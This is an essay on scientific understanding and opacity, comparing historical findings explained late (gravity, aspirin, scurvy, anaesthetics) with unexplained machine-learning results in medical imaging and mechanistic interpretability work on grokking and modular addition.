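Hubert and Malfatti (2022), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, point out that Newton, Leibniz and Huygens were all experts at working with the theory, so it was intelligible in the practical sense that de Regt and Dieks have in mind. But it conflicted with the three men's beliefs about matter. De Regt calls this a lack of "metaphysical intelligibility", while Hubert and Malfatti prefer to say that the theory didn't fit with the scientists' other beliefs.

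Over the following century and a half, the conflict faded. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict when Halley's comet would return, and in 1846 they used it to find Neptune. No one discovered how gravity crosses empty space, but the question troubled fewer and fewer people. The physicist Ernst Mach wrote in 1872 that gravity was still unintelligible but no longer seemed unusual.

I think Mach was right that physicists had merely got used to not understanding the mechanism of gravity, though he wasn't right about the theory as a whole. We can separate explanation from habit by asking what people could work out in 1850 that they couldn't in 1690. They could work out a great deal more about orbits, tides and comets, so they did understand the planets better. But they could say no more than Newton had about how the Sun pulls on the Earth.

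Getting used to something isn't always a mistake, because the old standard may have been wrong. Hubert and Malfatti argue that if Newton's theory had been true, scientists who gave up the demand for contact would have understood the phenomena better than those who kept it. But Huygens's complaint turned out to be a fairly good one, because in 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's theory with one in which mass curves space and time, and changes in gravity spread at the speed of light instead of acting instantly across a distance.

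Something similar may be happening with quantum mechanics, the theory that completed Bohr's explanation. According to Hubert and Malfatti, many physicists agree that the textbook version doesn't really make sense, but they tolerate this because it predicts so well. Researchers who work with a neural network every day could also stop finding it strange without being able to explain any more of its answers. A survey that asked them whether the network still seemed mysterious would not show whether they understood it better or had just got used to it.

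### Anaesthetics, lithium and quinine

Some findings still lack a full explanation. Surgeons have used ether since 1846, and around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. For decades this suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit a firefly protein, with no membrane present, at about the doses that make animals unconscious. Researchers have since identified several proteins in the brain on which anaesthetics act. Mice with one small change to one of these proteins are much harder to anaesthetise with certain injected drugs.

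Researchers know a great deal about what anaesthetics do to cells, but as of 2026 they still don't agree on how these effects combine to make a person unconscious, or on what consciousness is.

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. He had been looking for a poison in his patients' urine and used a lithium salt mainly because it dissolved well. Guinea pigs he injected with lithium became sluggish, possibly because he had made them ill, and he then tried it on people. Lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Researchers know that it inhibits several enzymes, including GSK-3, but they haven't settled which of these effects stabilises mood, and its US prescribing information lists the mechanism as unknown.

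Peruvian bark, the source of quinine, reached Europe in 1632. Wood wrote in 2015 that scientists still didn't fully understand how quinine kills the malaria parasite, although they had a probable mechanism.

| Finding | Found | Explained | Delay in years | What made the explanation possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit juice raises felodipine levels | 1989 | About 1990 (enzyme), 2006 (chemicals) | About 1, then 17 | Knowledge of drug-processing enzymes; juice without furanocoumarins |
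| Willow bark and aspirin relieve fever and pain | 1763 | 1971 | 208 | The discovery of prostaglandins; a way to measure them |
| Citrus cures scurvy | 1747 | 1932 | 185 | Guinea pigs; the concept of a vitamin |
| Balmer's formula fits the hydrogen lines | 1885 | 1913 | 28 | The electron, the nucleus and Planck's constant |
| Newton's law of gravity | 1687 | 1915, by a theory that replaced it | 228 | Relativity; the geometry of curved spaces |
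| Ether makes patients unconscious | 1846 | Partly | 180 so far | Studies of proteins and altered mice (incomplete) |
| Lithium calms mania | 1949 | Partly | 77 so far | Studies of enzymes (incomplete) |
| Quinine treats malaria | 1632 in Europe | Partly, as of 2015 | 383 by then | Study of the parasite (incomplete) |

These delays depend on where we start and stop counting, so an average would mean very little. Explaining aspirin took 208 years from Stone's letter but 74 from Bayer's tablet. Balmer's formula took 28 years, or 41 if Bohr's assumption about orbits counts as a gap in the explanation. The last column is more useful because it shows that the decisive step in almost every explained case was a discovery in a neighbouring field. The people who made it often weren't trying to explain the finding, as was true of von Euler for aspirin and Planck for hydrogen lines.

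The explained cases also seem to be a different kind of problem from the unexplained ones. Scientists had one main thing to find in each of the cases involving furanocoumarins, vitamin C and the hydrogen atom. Anaesthetics and lithium each act on many parts of the brain at once, and it is hard to work out how the effects combine. This fits Price and Rai's contrast between non-intuitiveness and complexity. But eight cases are too few to establish the pattern, particularly since they were picked because they make good stories.

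### The cases nobody remembers

Any list of such findings leaves out most of the failures. Historians write about willow bark because it led to aspirin, and much less about the hundreds of other barks, roots and powders that people trusted but that did nothing. Doctors bled patients for some two thousand years and were sure it helped. For most diseases, the eventual explanation was that patients had recovered on their own or despite the treatment. Scientists may therefore explain a strange finding, show that it was an artefact, or leave it unexplained. To know how often each happens, we would need a list of strange findings drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

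I know of no complete list of findings that worked before anyone knew why, but approved drugs are a partial substitute because regulators record all of them, not just the famous ones. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, started from estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug mainly acts) and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. They used software to predict targets from the drugs' chemical structures. When they checked the predictions for drugs that supposedly had no known target, they found that other scientists had already published most of the targets, but the standard databases had missed them. Only 13 drugs approved in the United States were left without a known target.

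This sounds very encouraging, since it means that scientists have found a target for nearly every drug. There are two reasons for caution.

The first problem is that knowing a drug's target does not necessarily explain how the drug works. Researchers know at least one protein on which the anaesthetic propofol acts, so a count based on known targets would treat propofol as explained. The gap between 7% and 18% reflects the same problem. A stricter standard, such as knowing why a drug helps one patient and not another, would leave many more drugs unexplained.

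Many drugs were never mysterious in the first place, because companies now often choose a target and then look for a molecule that acts on it. *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (Eder and colleagues, 2014) found that 78 of 113 drugs that worked in a new way and were approved by US regulators between 1999 and 2013 had come from research that began with a target. These drugs shouldn't count as cases where the explanation came later. A fair test would take only drugs that doctors adopted without knowing the target, perhaps all those in use in 1950, and count how many had a well-supported mechanism fifty years later. The share would probably be high, given how much biology advanced in that time, but almost certainly lower than the share among all drugs.

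Even that figure would cover only drugs that work. Regulators approve a drug only after trials have shown an effect, so most artefacts have been ruled out by then. A correlation that a machine-learning model has just found hasn't been tested this way. We can therefore learn something from the drug count about how often scientists explain real effects, but very little about how many strange correlations are real.

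### A phenomenon and a trained model

These cases are also hard to apply to neural networks because they are mainly evidence about system opacity rather than tool opacity. In all of them except Balmer's formula and Newton's law, people wanted to understand a part of nature, and even those two were short rules that anyone with some mathematics could read.

One advantage of studying nature is that it stays the same. Hydrogen gave off the same red light in 1913 as in 1885, so Bohr could explain exactly what Balmer had described. Scurvy was the same disease for Holst as for Lind. Knowledge could build up over generations and in several countries, even when a navy forgot what it had learned. A trained network also stays the same if someone keeps a copy of its weights, but its owner may delete it, keep it secret or replace it with a new one. People also have less reason to keep studying an old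 network. Sailors kept dying of scurvy until doctors got it right, but few people would spend 28 years, the time between Balmer's work and Bohr's, on a network that nobody uses.

Explanations of natural phenomena also tend to apply more widely than explanations of neural networks. Every hydrogen atom has the same structure, so Bohr had to explain only one. Two networks trained on the same data can end up with quite different weights if they start from different random values, so researchers have to check whether an explanation of one holds for the other.

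In other ways a network is much easier to study. Vane had to grind up lungs to see what aspirin did, and Holst and Frølich needed the luck of choosing guinea pigs. A researcher who has a network's weights can copy it, give it the same input a million times, and switch off any part of it to see what changes, which no anaesthetist can do with a patient's brain. This may well shorten the delays, especially where the obstacle used to be a lack of suitable experiments, but it may not help much where an idea was missing. Chemists knew the full structure of aspirin for a century before Vane's experiment and could make as much of it as they liked, but nobody could have known that it blocks prostaglandins until someone had discovered prostaglandins.

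## Have surprising findings made by machine learning later been explained?

Scurvy remained unexplained for 185 years after Lind's trial. Machine learning is much newer, but since about 2017, networks trained on medical images have produced several results that experts couldn't explain, and researchers have had some time to investigate. They have partly explained the best-known one. Others are still nearly as puzzling as they were at first, and at least one equally impressive result was an artefact.

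### Telling men from women by the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels, the fovea (the spot that gives the sharpest vision) and the optic disc (the pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye). Ophthalmologists use these photographs to look for disease, but they can't tell a patient's sex from one better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

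Neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which here is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Their model scored 0.97 in both groups.

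To find out how, the researchers made saliency maps, also called heat maps, and showed them to ophthalmologists, who didn't know what each map was meant to explain. The maps for sex highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps showed where the useful information might be but not what it was. They also came from smaller, less accurate networks that the researchers had trained separately, not from the model that scored 0.97.

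Ophthalmologists suggested many explanations, including the thickness of the optic nerve head and traces of mascara. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) tested several. The Google researchers hadn't shared their network, so Dieck's group built another, which identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. One hypothesis was that it detected a patchwork of cells found only in women. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, so neighbouring cells may use different ones. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. If the network depended on the patchwork, it should have classified them as male, but it classified 33 of 36 as female.

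Dieck and colleagues then covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc usually changed the answer most. They examined this area in hundreds of photographs and noticed that the angles between certain blood vessels differed between men and women. An earlier study had described women's eyeballs as more rugby-ball-shaped, which would bring the upper and lower vessels closer together and might explain the difference.

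They taught people to use this clue in an online quiz. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%. So the difference in angles seems to be real, but it can't be the main reason for the network's success unless people are very bad at judging it.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues did this more systematically in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023). They trained a network on one set of photographs and used heat maps and artificially altered images to suggest sex differences. When they altered a photograph to make the network classify it more strongly as male, for instance, thick vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc appeared. They turned these observations into 14 measurements and tried them on 100 new photographs, where nine differed significantly between men and women. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs,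 and five differed again. Men had more branches in their blood vessels, for example, and a darker area around the disc.

The differences are small, however. Men had an average of 351 branches and women 335, but individuals typically differed from the average for their sex by about 60. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has more branches than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time. The researchers suggest that the network may combine many such weak clues.

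The five differences may not all hold for eyes in general. The 400 photographs came from 297 patients, so some weren't independent. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found no significant difference in the density of small vessels near the fovea, and notes that earlier studies had reported differences in both directions. But Delavari's group measured vessels over a wider area, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

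Takehiro Yamashita's group in Japan used features that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure. They combined 42 of them, including vessel angles, the shape of the disc and the colour of the area around it, to identify sex with an AUC of about 0.80 in people aged 40 or over. In an earlier group of children, their measurements identified sex with 56.3% accuracy at an average age of eight and a half and 73.1% three years later. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) think sex hormones may be responsible, but they call this a hypothesis and still describe the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

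Ophthalmologists now know of several differences between men's and women's eyes that few of them had looked for before, so system opacity has fallen, but tool opacity has fallen much less. The gap between the scores of 0.80 and 0.97 is only a rough guide to how much remains unexplained, because the scores come from different groups of people. Some networks also do worse on photographs from elsewhere. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that one such model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, so part of its success may have depended on how or where the original photographs were taken.

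### Predicting heart attacks from the same photographs

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict who would have a heart attack or another serious cardiovascular event within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Predicting risk from a photograph would be useful because most such calculators require a blood sample and the patient's history, and in one American register fewer than 30% of patients had all the necessary data.

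This result is less mysterious than the one about sex. The researchers' networks could estimate a patient's age to within about three years and systolic blood pressure to within about 11 mmHg. Age alone predicted cardiovascular events with an AUC of 0.66, and so did blood pressure alone. A network could therefore come close to an AUC of 0.70 by detecting signs of age and high blood pressure, without finding any unknown cause of heart disease. Adding the network's prediction to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72, which also suggests that the prediction contained little information that SCORE lacked. But only 105 people in the test had an event, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

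In 2021, another team, working in South Korea and Singapore, trained a network to estimate from retinal photographs how much calcium had built up in patients' coronary arteries. Its scores predicted cardiovascular events about as well as calcium scores from CT scans did. This is good evidence that the photographs contain useful information about the heart, but it doesn't show which features carry that information.

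Tool opacity has fallen a little here, because there is a plausible account of what such a network does. System opacity has hardly changed, because doctors already knew that age and blood pressure affect the heart and that high blood pressure damages the vessels of the eye.

### Pain in the knee

In the United States, Black patients with osteoarthritis report more knee pain on average than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that radiologists' usual grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in largely white British populations, misses some of the damage.

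In 2021, Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and their colleagues trained a network to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. They trained it on 2,877 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, and tested it on 1,295 others. The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grades. They also accounted for 43% of the gap in pain between Black and other patients, compared with 9% for the standard grades.

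The researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain probably comes from the knee. But they couldn't identify the features responsible, and there seems to be no established account of them yet. A surgeon can't learn what to repair from the network's score.

Another possible explanation is that the network recognises a patient's race from the X-ray and predicts more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage to their knees. The score would then account for part of the racial gap in pain simply because it contains information about race. To support a claim about knees, the score also has to predict pain among patients of the same race, preferably on X-rays from other studies.

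Tool opacity has barely changed, but system opacity has fallen slightly if the researchers' conclusion is right, because doctors now know to look inside the knee for the causes of more of the pain.

### Race in medical images

In 2022 Judy Gichoya and her colleagues showed that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images of several parts of the body, which radiologists can't do. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

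The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while the diseases recorded for each patient and the density of breast tissue each gave 0.61. They also blurred the images, cut out regions and removed either coarse or fine detail. The networks still did well on some images so degraded that a radiologist couldn't recognise them as X-rays. No single part of the body seemed to contain the information about race.

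Later work found that some of a network's ability to predict race from chest X-rays comes from how technicians take and process the images. William Lotter reported in 2024 that the view from which an X-ray was taken, and changes that imitate different exposure settings, affected a network's predictions of race. Adjusting for such factors reduced a bias that had made the network more likely to miss disease in some groups. These factors didn't fully explain how the network could predict race.

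Networks' ability to predict race from medical images may never have a single explanation, as grapefruit juice's effect on drugs did once furanocoumarins were identified. Race is a social category that correlates with ancestry, where people live, which hospitals treat them and which machines those hospitals own, and a network could use a little of each. Lotter's work made the tool somewhat less opaque, but doctors have learned hardly anything new about the body from it.

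### Beer, beans and the X-ray machine

A network's success can also have nothing to do with the part of the body in the picture. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how Peter Schilling, Brandon Hill and Frances Koback trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Medical Independent (2025), though nobody has a serious theory of how eating beans would affect a knee X-ray. The beer score is higher than the one Poplin's group obtained for heart attacks, so a good score alone can't show that a network has discovered something about the body.

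The researchers attributed the results to clues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic. Presumably people at some clinics drank more beer, so a network that could tell the clinics apart could guess better about beer. A separate paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), discusses a similar shortcut in predicting how patients will fare. The beer and beans X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the collection that Pierson and Obermeyer's group had used to study pain. This makes it more important to test the pain finding on another collection, though it doesn't show that the finding is an artefact, since there are good reasons for a knee X-ray to contain information about knee pain.

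Dartmouth Health reports that attempts to remove the clues were only marginally successful, because the networks learned to use other patterns instead. They could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Other medical artefacts are easier to understand. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions networks that appeared to recognise a collapsed lung but were using the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a network would do worst on untreated patients, who need it most.

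Heat maps can miss this kind of mistake. If a map highlights a patient's shoulder or a letter in the corner of the image, researchers know something is wrong. But *Mask of Truth* points out that in photographs of the eye, a network may use the correct region but the wrong feature within it. The maps that highlighted the optic disc in Poplin's study therefore don't rule out an artefact. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adds that shortcuts are hard to anticipate because people often have no concept for what a network is using.

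Schilling's group made its networks less opaque by explaining roughly why they succeeded. But the explanation taught researchers nothing new about knees, because the prediction had nothing to do with them.

### How many tests does a strange correlation need?

Suppose researchers have 2,000 surprising correlations, of which 100 (5%) are real. They check each one with a test that detects 80% of real correlations (its power) and wrongly passes 5% of false ones. Then 80 real correlations pass, along with 95 of the 1,900 false ones. Only about 46% of the 175 that pass are real, so a correlation that passes is still slightly more likely to be false than real.

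If the researchers run a second, independent test on those 175 correlations, about 64 of the 80 real ones pass again, along with about 5 of the 95 false ones. A correlation that has passed both tests is therefore about 93% likely to be real.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on how many correlations were real in the first place:

| Share real before testing | Likely to be real after one positive test | After two independent positive tests |
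|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 46% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% |

Nobody knows which row best describes the correlations machine-learning models find. The share is probably higher when there is a plausible mechanism, as with blood vessels and heart disease, than when there is none, as with beans and knees.

Delavari and colleagues used a two-stage procedure of this kind. Their results also show why the second test is useful even when an effect is real. Relative to the variation between individuals, the difference between men and women in the number of vessel branches was almost four times as large in the first 100 photographs as in the next 400. Researchers who select the strongest results from a small sample tend to select those that chance has exaggerated.

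But the second test has to break the link between beer and the X-ray machine, for example by using people who were all X-rayed on one machine. Testing the beer network on more X-rays from the same clinics would only make its success look even less like chance, because the correlation is real in those clinics.

Suppose that 40 of the 95 false correlations passed the first test because of a quirk in how a hospital takes its images, and that the second test uses images with the same quirk. All 40 pass again, along with about 3 of the other 55. That leaves 64 real findings and 43 false ones, so a finding that has passed both tests is only about 60% likely to be real.

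*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined networks that seemed to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Their developers had often taken the images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, so a network could do well by telling the collections apart. The same shortcuts sometimes worked on outside data too, and the paper warns that even a test on images from another hospital may fail to expose a bad model.

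### Can an opaque model still lead to a sound discovery?

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that whether scientists should rely on a model they can't understand depends on what they use it for. He draws on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone comes up with an idea and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will judge it by experiments. Similarly, if scientists only use a network to come up with a hypothesis, and then establish it by other means, the network's opacity doesn't weaken their evidence. Opacity is a problem when the network's output is itself the finding, as when a doctor acts on a diagnosis that nobody can check.

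Duede's clearest example comes from mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians can describe it using either geometry or algebra. They suspected that the two descriptions were connected but didn't know how. In work published in 2021, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic number called the signature from a knot's geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. They then found that three measurements contributed most to its success, and mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope. Their first conjecture about it failed on some specially constructed knots, but they revised it and proved the following theorem:

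|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) and inj(K) are two other geometric measurements, and c is a fixed number. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. Anyone with the necessary training can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved. System opacity fell, if we count knots as a system, but tool opacity stayed almost the same.

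One objection is that the researchers did look into the network when they worked out which measurements mattered. Duede replies that this involved only the inputs, which they already understood, and that they could have found the same three measurements by trying different combinations. This seems right for knots, but trying combinations would be much harder with a retinal photograph, whose inputs are tens of thousands of pixels, none of which corresponds to anything an ophthalmologist could measure. This may be partly why mathematicians were able to prove a theorem, while ophthalmologists have only a list of partial clues.

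Duede's other example is about aftershocks, the smaller earthquakes that follow a large one. In 2018, researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur. It had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Engineers use one of these quantities to predict when metal will bend permanently. Duede considers the finding a major improvement in our understanding of earthquakes.

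Other scientists have since cast doubt on how much the network discovered. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers predicted aftershocks about as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. Their formula used a place's distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. The network's high score had therefore shown that the old theory was weak, but not that aftershocks follow a subtle pattern that only a complex model could detect. Seismologists still learned something about earthquakes, though less than it first seemed, and gained a transparent model that could replace the network.

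This suggests that opacity is a drawback even when scientists use a model only for ideas. If they can't tell which correlations are likely to be artefacts, they will spend more time and money testing bad hypotheses. In the example with 2,000 correlations, an expert who could discard half of the false ones by examining the model would raise the share of real correlations among those that passed a single test from 46% to about 63%. This doesn't refute Duede's main argument, since he never claimed that a network's suggestions are always good. But opacity may considerably affect how often scientists make discoveries, even if it doesn't affect whether those discoveries are justified.

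Even a convincing explanation has to be tested. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which collects arguments on both sides of this issue, gives the example of drugs that doctors once prescribed to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The reasoning seemed sound, but the drugs increased deaths. Researchers who find a plausible reason why a network associates a certain vessel with heart disease still have to check that the reason is correct.

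### Hypotheses from inside scientific models

In most of these cases, researchers used the network mainly to make predictions and looked for the explanation in the images. More recently, some have examined the inside of networks trained on biological data, hoping to find knowledge that biologists don't have yet.

Elana Simon and James Zou, for example, published a study in 2025 of a network trained on the sequences of many proteins. They separated its internal activity into features and compared these with what biologists already knew. One feature responded to a short pattern, called a Nudix box, that occurs in a family of enzymes. It also responded to a protein that their database did not label as having the pattern. They checked another database, which did list the pattern for that protein, but they did not confirm it by experiment. They had therefore used the inside of the network to fill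 a gap in the first database. Tool opacity fell, because they could say what one part of the network responded to. Biologists learned very little about proteins from this example, since someone had already recorded the answer.

In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported on a model that detected Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in patients' blood. They found that it relied largely on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had not been using as a sign of Alzheimer's. They then built a simpler model based on fragment length and tested it on a separate group of patients, with encouraging results. This made the tool less opaque and gave biologists a new hypothesis. But testing more patients can't show why the lengths differ, and after the beer study, one might ask whether clinics had collected or stored patients' blood differently from healthy people's.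 To find out, a laboratory would have to process samples from both groups in exactly the same way, and then determine what cuts the DNA to different lengths.

The best example of a hypothesis that laboratories have tested thoroughly comes from 2023, when a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported using neural networks to search for new antibiotics. The researchers measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on bacteria and trained networks on the results. They then used the networks to assess about 12 million other compounds and to identify which part of each promising molecule was responsible for its high score. After testing 283 compounds, they found a new structural class that killed drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice. Further experiments suggested that it works by disrupting the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

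Both kinds of opacity decreased in this case, though neither disappeared. The chemists knew which part of a molecule had led to a prediction, but not how the networks had calculated that prediction. They learned from experiments on bacteria how the compounds probably kill them, because the networks had predicted only whether a compound would work.

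## Are neural networks themselves better understood than they were?

The chemists who found the new antibiotics didn't need to know how their networks worked. Researchers in another field, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks.

Researchers have now worked out most of the rules by which one kind of tiny network turns inputs into outputs. They have worked out only a small fraction of the rules that the large language models used by millions of people follow.

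### A network that adds on a clock

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which we add two numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 12. Addition modulo any other number p works the same way, on a clock with p hours.

In 2022, Alethea Power and her colleagues trained small networks on tasks of this kind. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on examples they hadn't seen. Much later in training, they suddenly began to get the unseen examples right too. Power's group called this grokking.

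*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a network can get its training examples right in two ways. It can store each answer separately, like a lookup table, which is useless for any pair of numbers missing from it, or it can follow a rule that covers every pair. Grokking looked like a sudden switch from a table to a rule, but nobody knew what the rule was or why it took so long to appear.

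Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule. They trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature version of the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and they trained it on 30% of them. By examining the weights, they found that the network adds roughly like this:

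1. It turns each input, a and b, into an angle on a circle. It represents the angle of a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, where the whole number k sets how many times we go round the circle in counting from 0 to p.
2. It combines the two angles using rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and computes the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The score is 1 when c is correct, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.
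4. It adds up the scores from circles with different values of k and picks the c with the highest total.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. On a circle with k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. Together they make 463 degrees, which is one full turn plus 103 degrees, the position of 2. The scores for all seven possible answers, with k = 1 and k = 2, are:

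| Possible answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One circle is enough to find the right answer here, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score only 0.38 less. The second circle widens that gap to 1.60. If we add a third, with k = 3, the correct answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. More circles matter a great deal when p is 113, because the nearest wrong answers score 0.998 on a circle with k = 1, against 1 for the correct answer, and a little noise could put a wrong answer ahead. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

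### How the account was tested, and the end of a puzzle

Finding waves in the weights doesn't prove that the network uses them, so Nanda and colleagues changed the network and checked whether its performance changed as their account predicted. They measured performance by the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce, which is higher when the network assigns lower probability to the right answers.

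Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance. The researchers also replaced 433 of the network's 512 middle-layer neurons with the simple formulas their account gave for them, which raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. When they instead blocked the ten directions of activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

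They could then see what had happened before the sudden improvement by measuring how much the network depended on the five frequencies at each stage of training. They found three phases. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised examples and didn't use the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually built the clock, but its results on unseen sums hardly changed because the memorised answers were still interfering. Over the next few thousand passes, it shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply.

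The network sheds them because of weight decay, a common training technique that constantly shrinks the weights. Once the clock works, it can produce the answers with smaller weights than the memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the researchers' networks didn't grok.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) developed this idea by proposing that a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, where a circuit is a group of connected parts that together do one job. The memorising circuit has to store more as the training set grows, but the generalising circuit doesn't. A network that has grokked should therefore lose its ability to generalise if it is trained further on too few examples. The researchers tested this prediction and found that it held. Nobody had reported the effect before, so this is better evidence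 for the explanation than a fit to something already observed.

Grokking therefore stopped being much of a mystery within about a year. Nanda's group acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a very small network, and that they still couldn't predict when the jump would come.

### Clock or pizza?

Even this account needed correcting. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that a small change in design led to what seemed to be a different method. These networks averaged the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by identifying that line.

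This fails if the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on an ordinary clock, because their average is the centre, which is on every line. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 33% of the time, and three together gave it 91%. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the outputs from each of these circles, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

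A network's method then seemed as if it might depend on trivial details of its design. If it did, researchers would have to start again with every new network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

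Similarly, in the table for 5 + 4, the circle with k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the circle with k = 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 gets a positive score from both. McCracken's group found this pattern in networks of several designs and depths, and showed that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p.

Some of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded the networks that Zhong's group had published and found that, in the first layer of neurons, the supposed clock had the same disc-shaped arrangement of points as the pizza. They concluded that the clock, as Zhong's group described it, "does not occur naturally in practice". But *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested networks that add modulo 31 and found outputs that fitted the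 clock formula, with almost no sign of the pizza. Both findings may be right, since one concerns the first layer and the other the final output, and the networks also differed in design.

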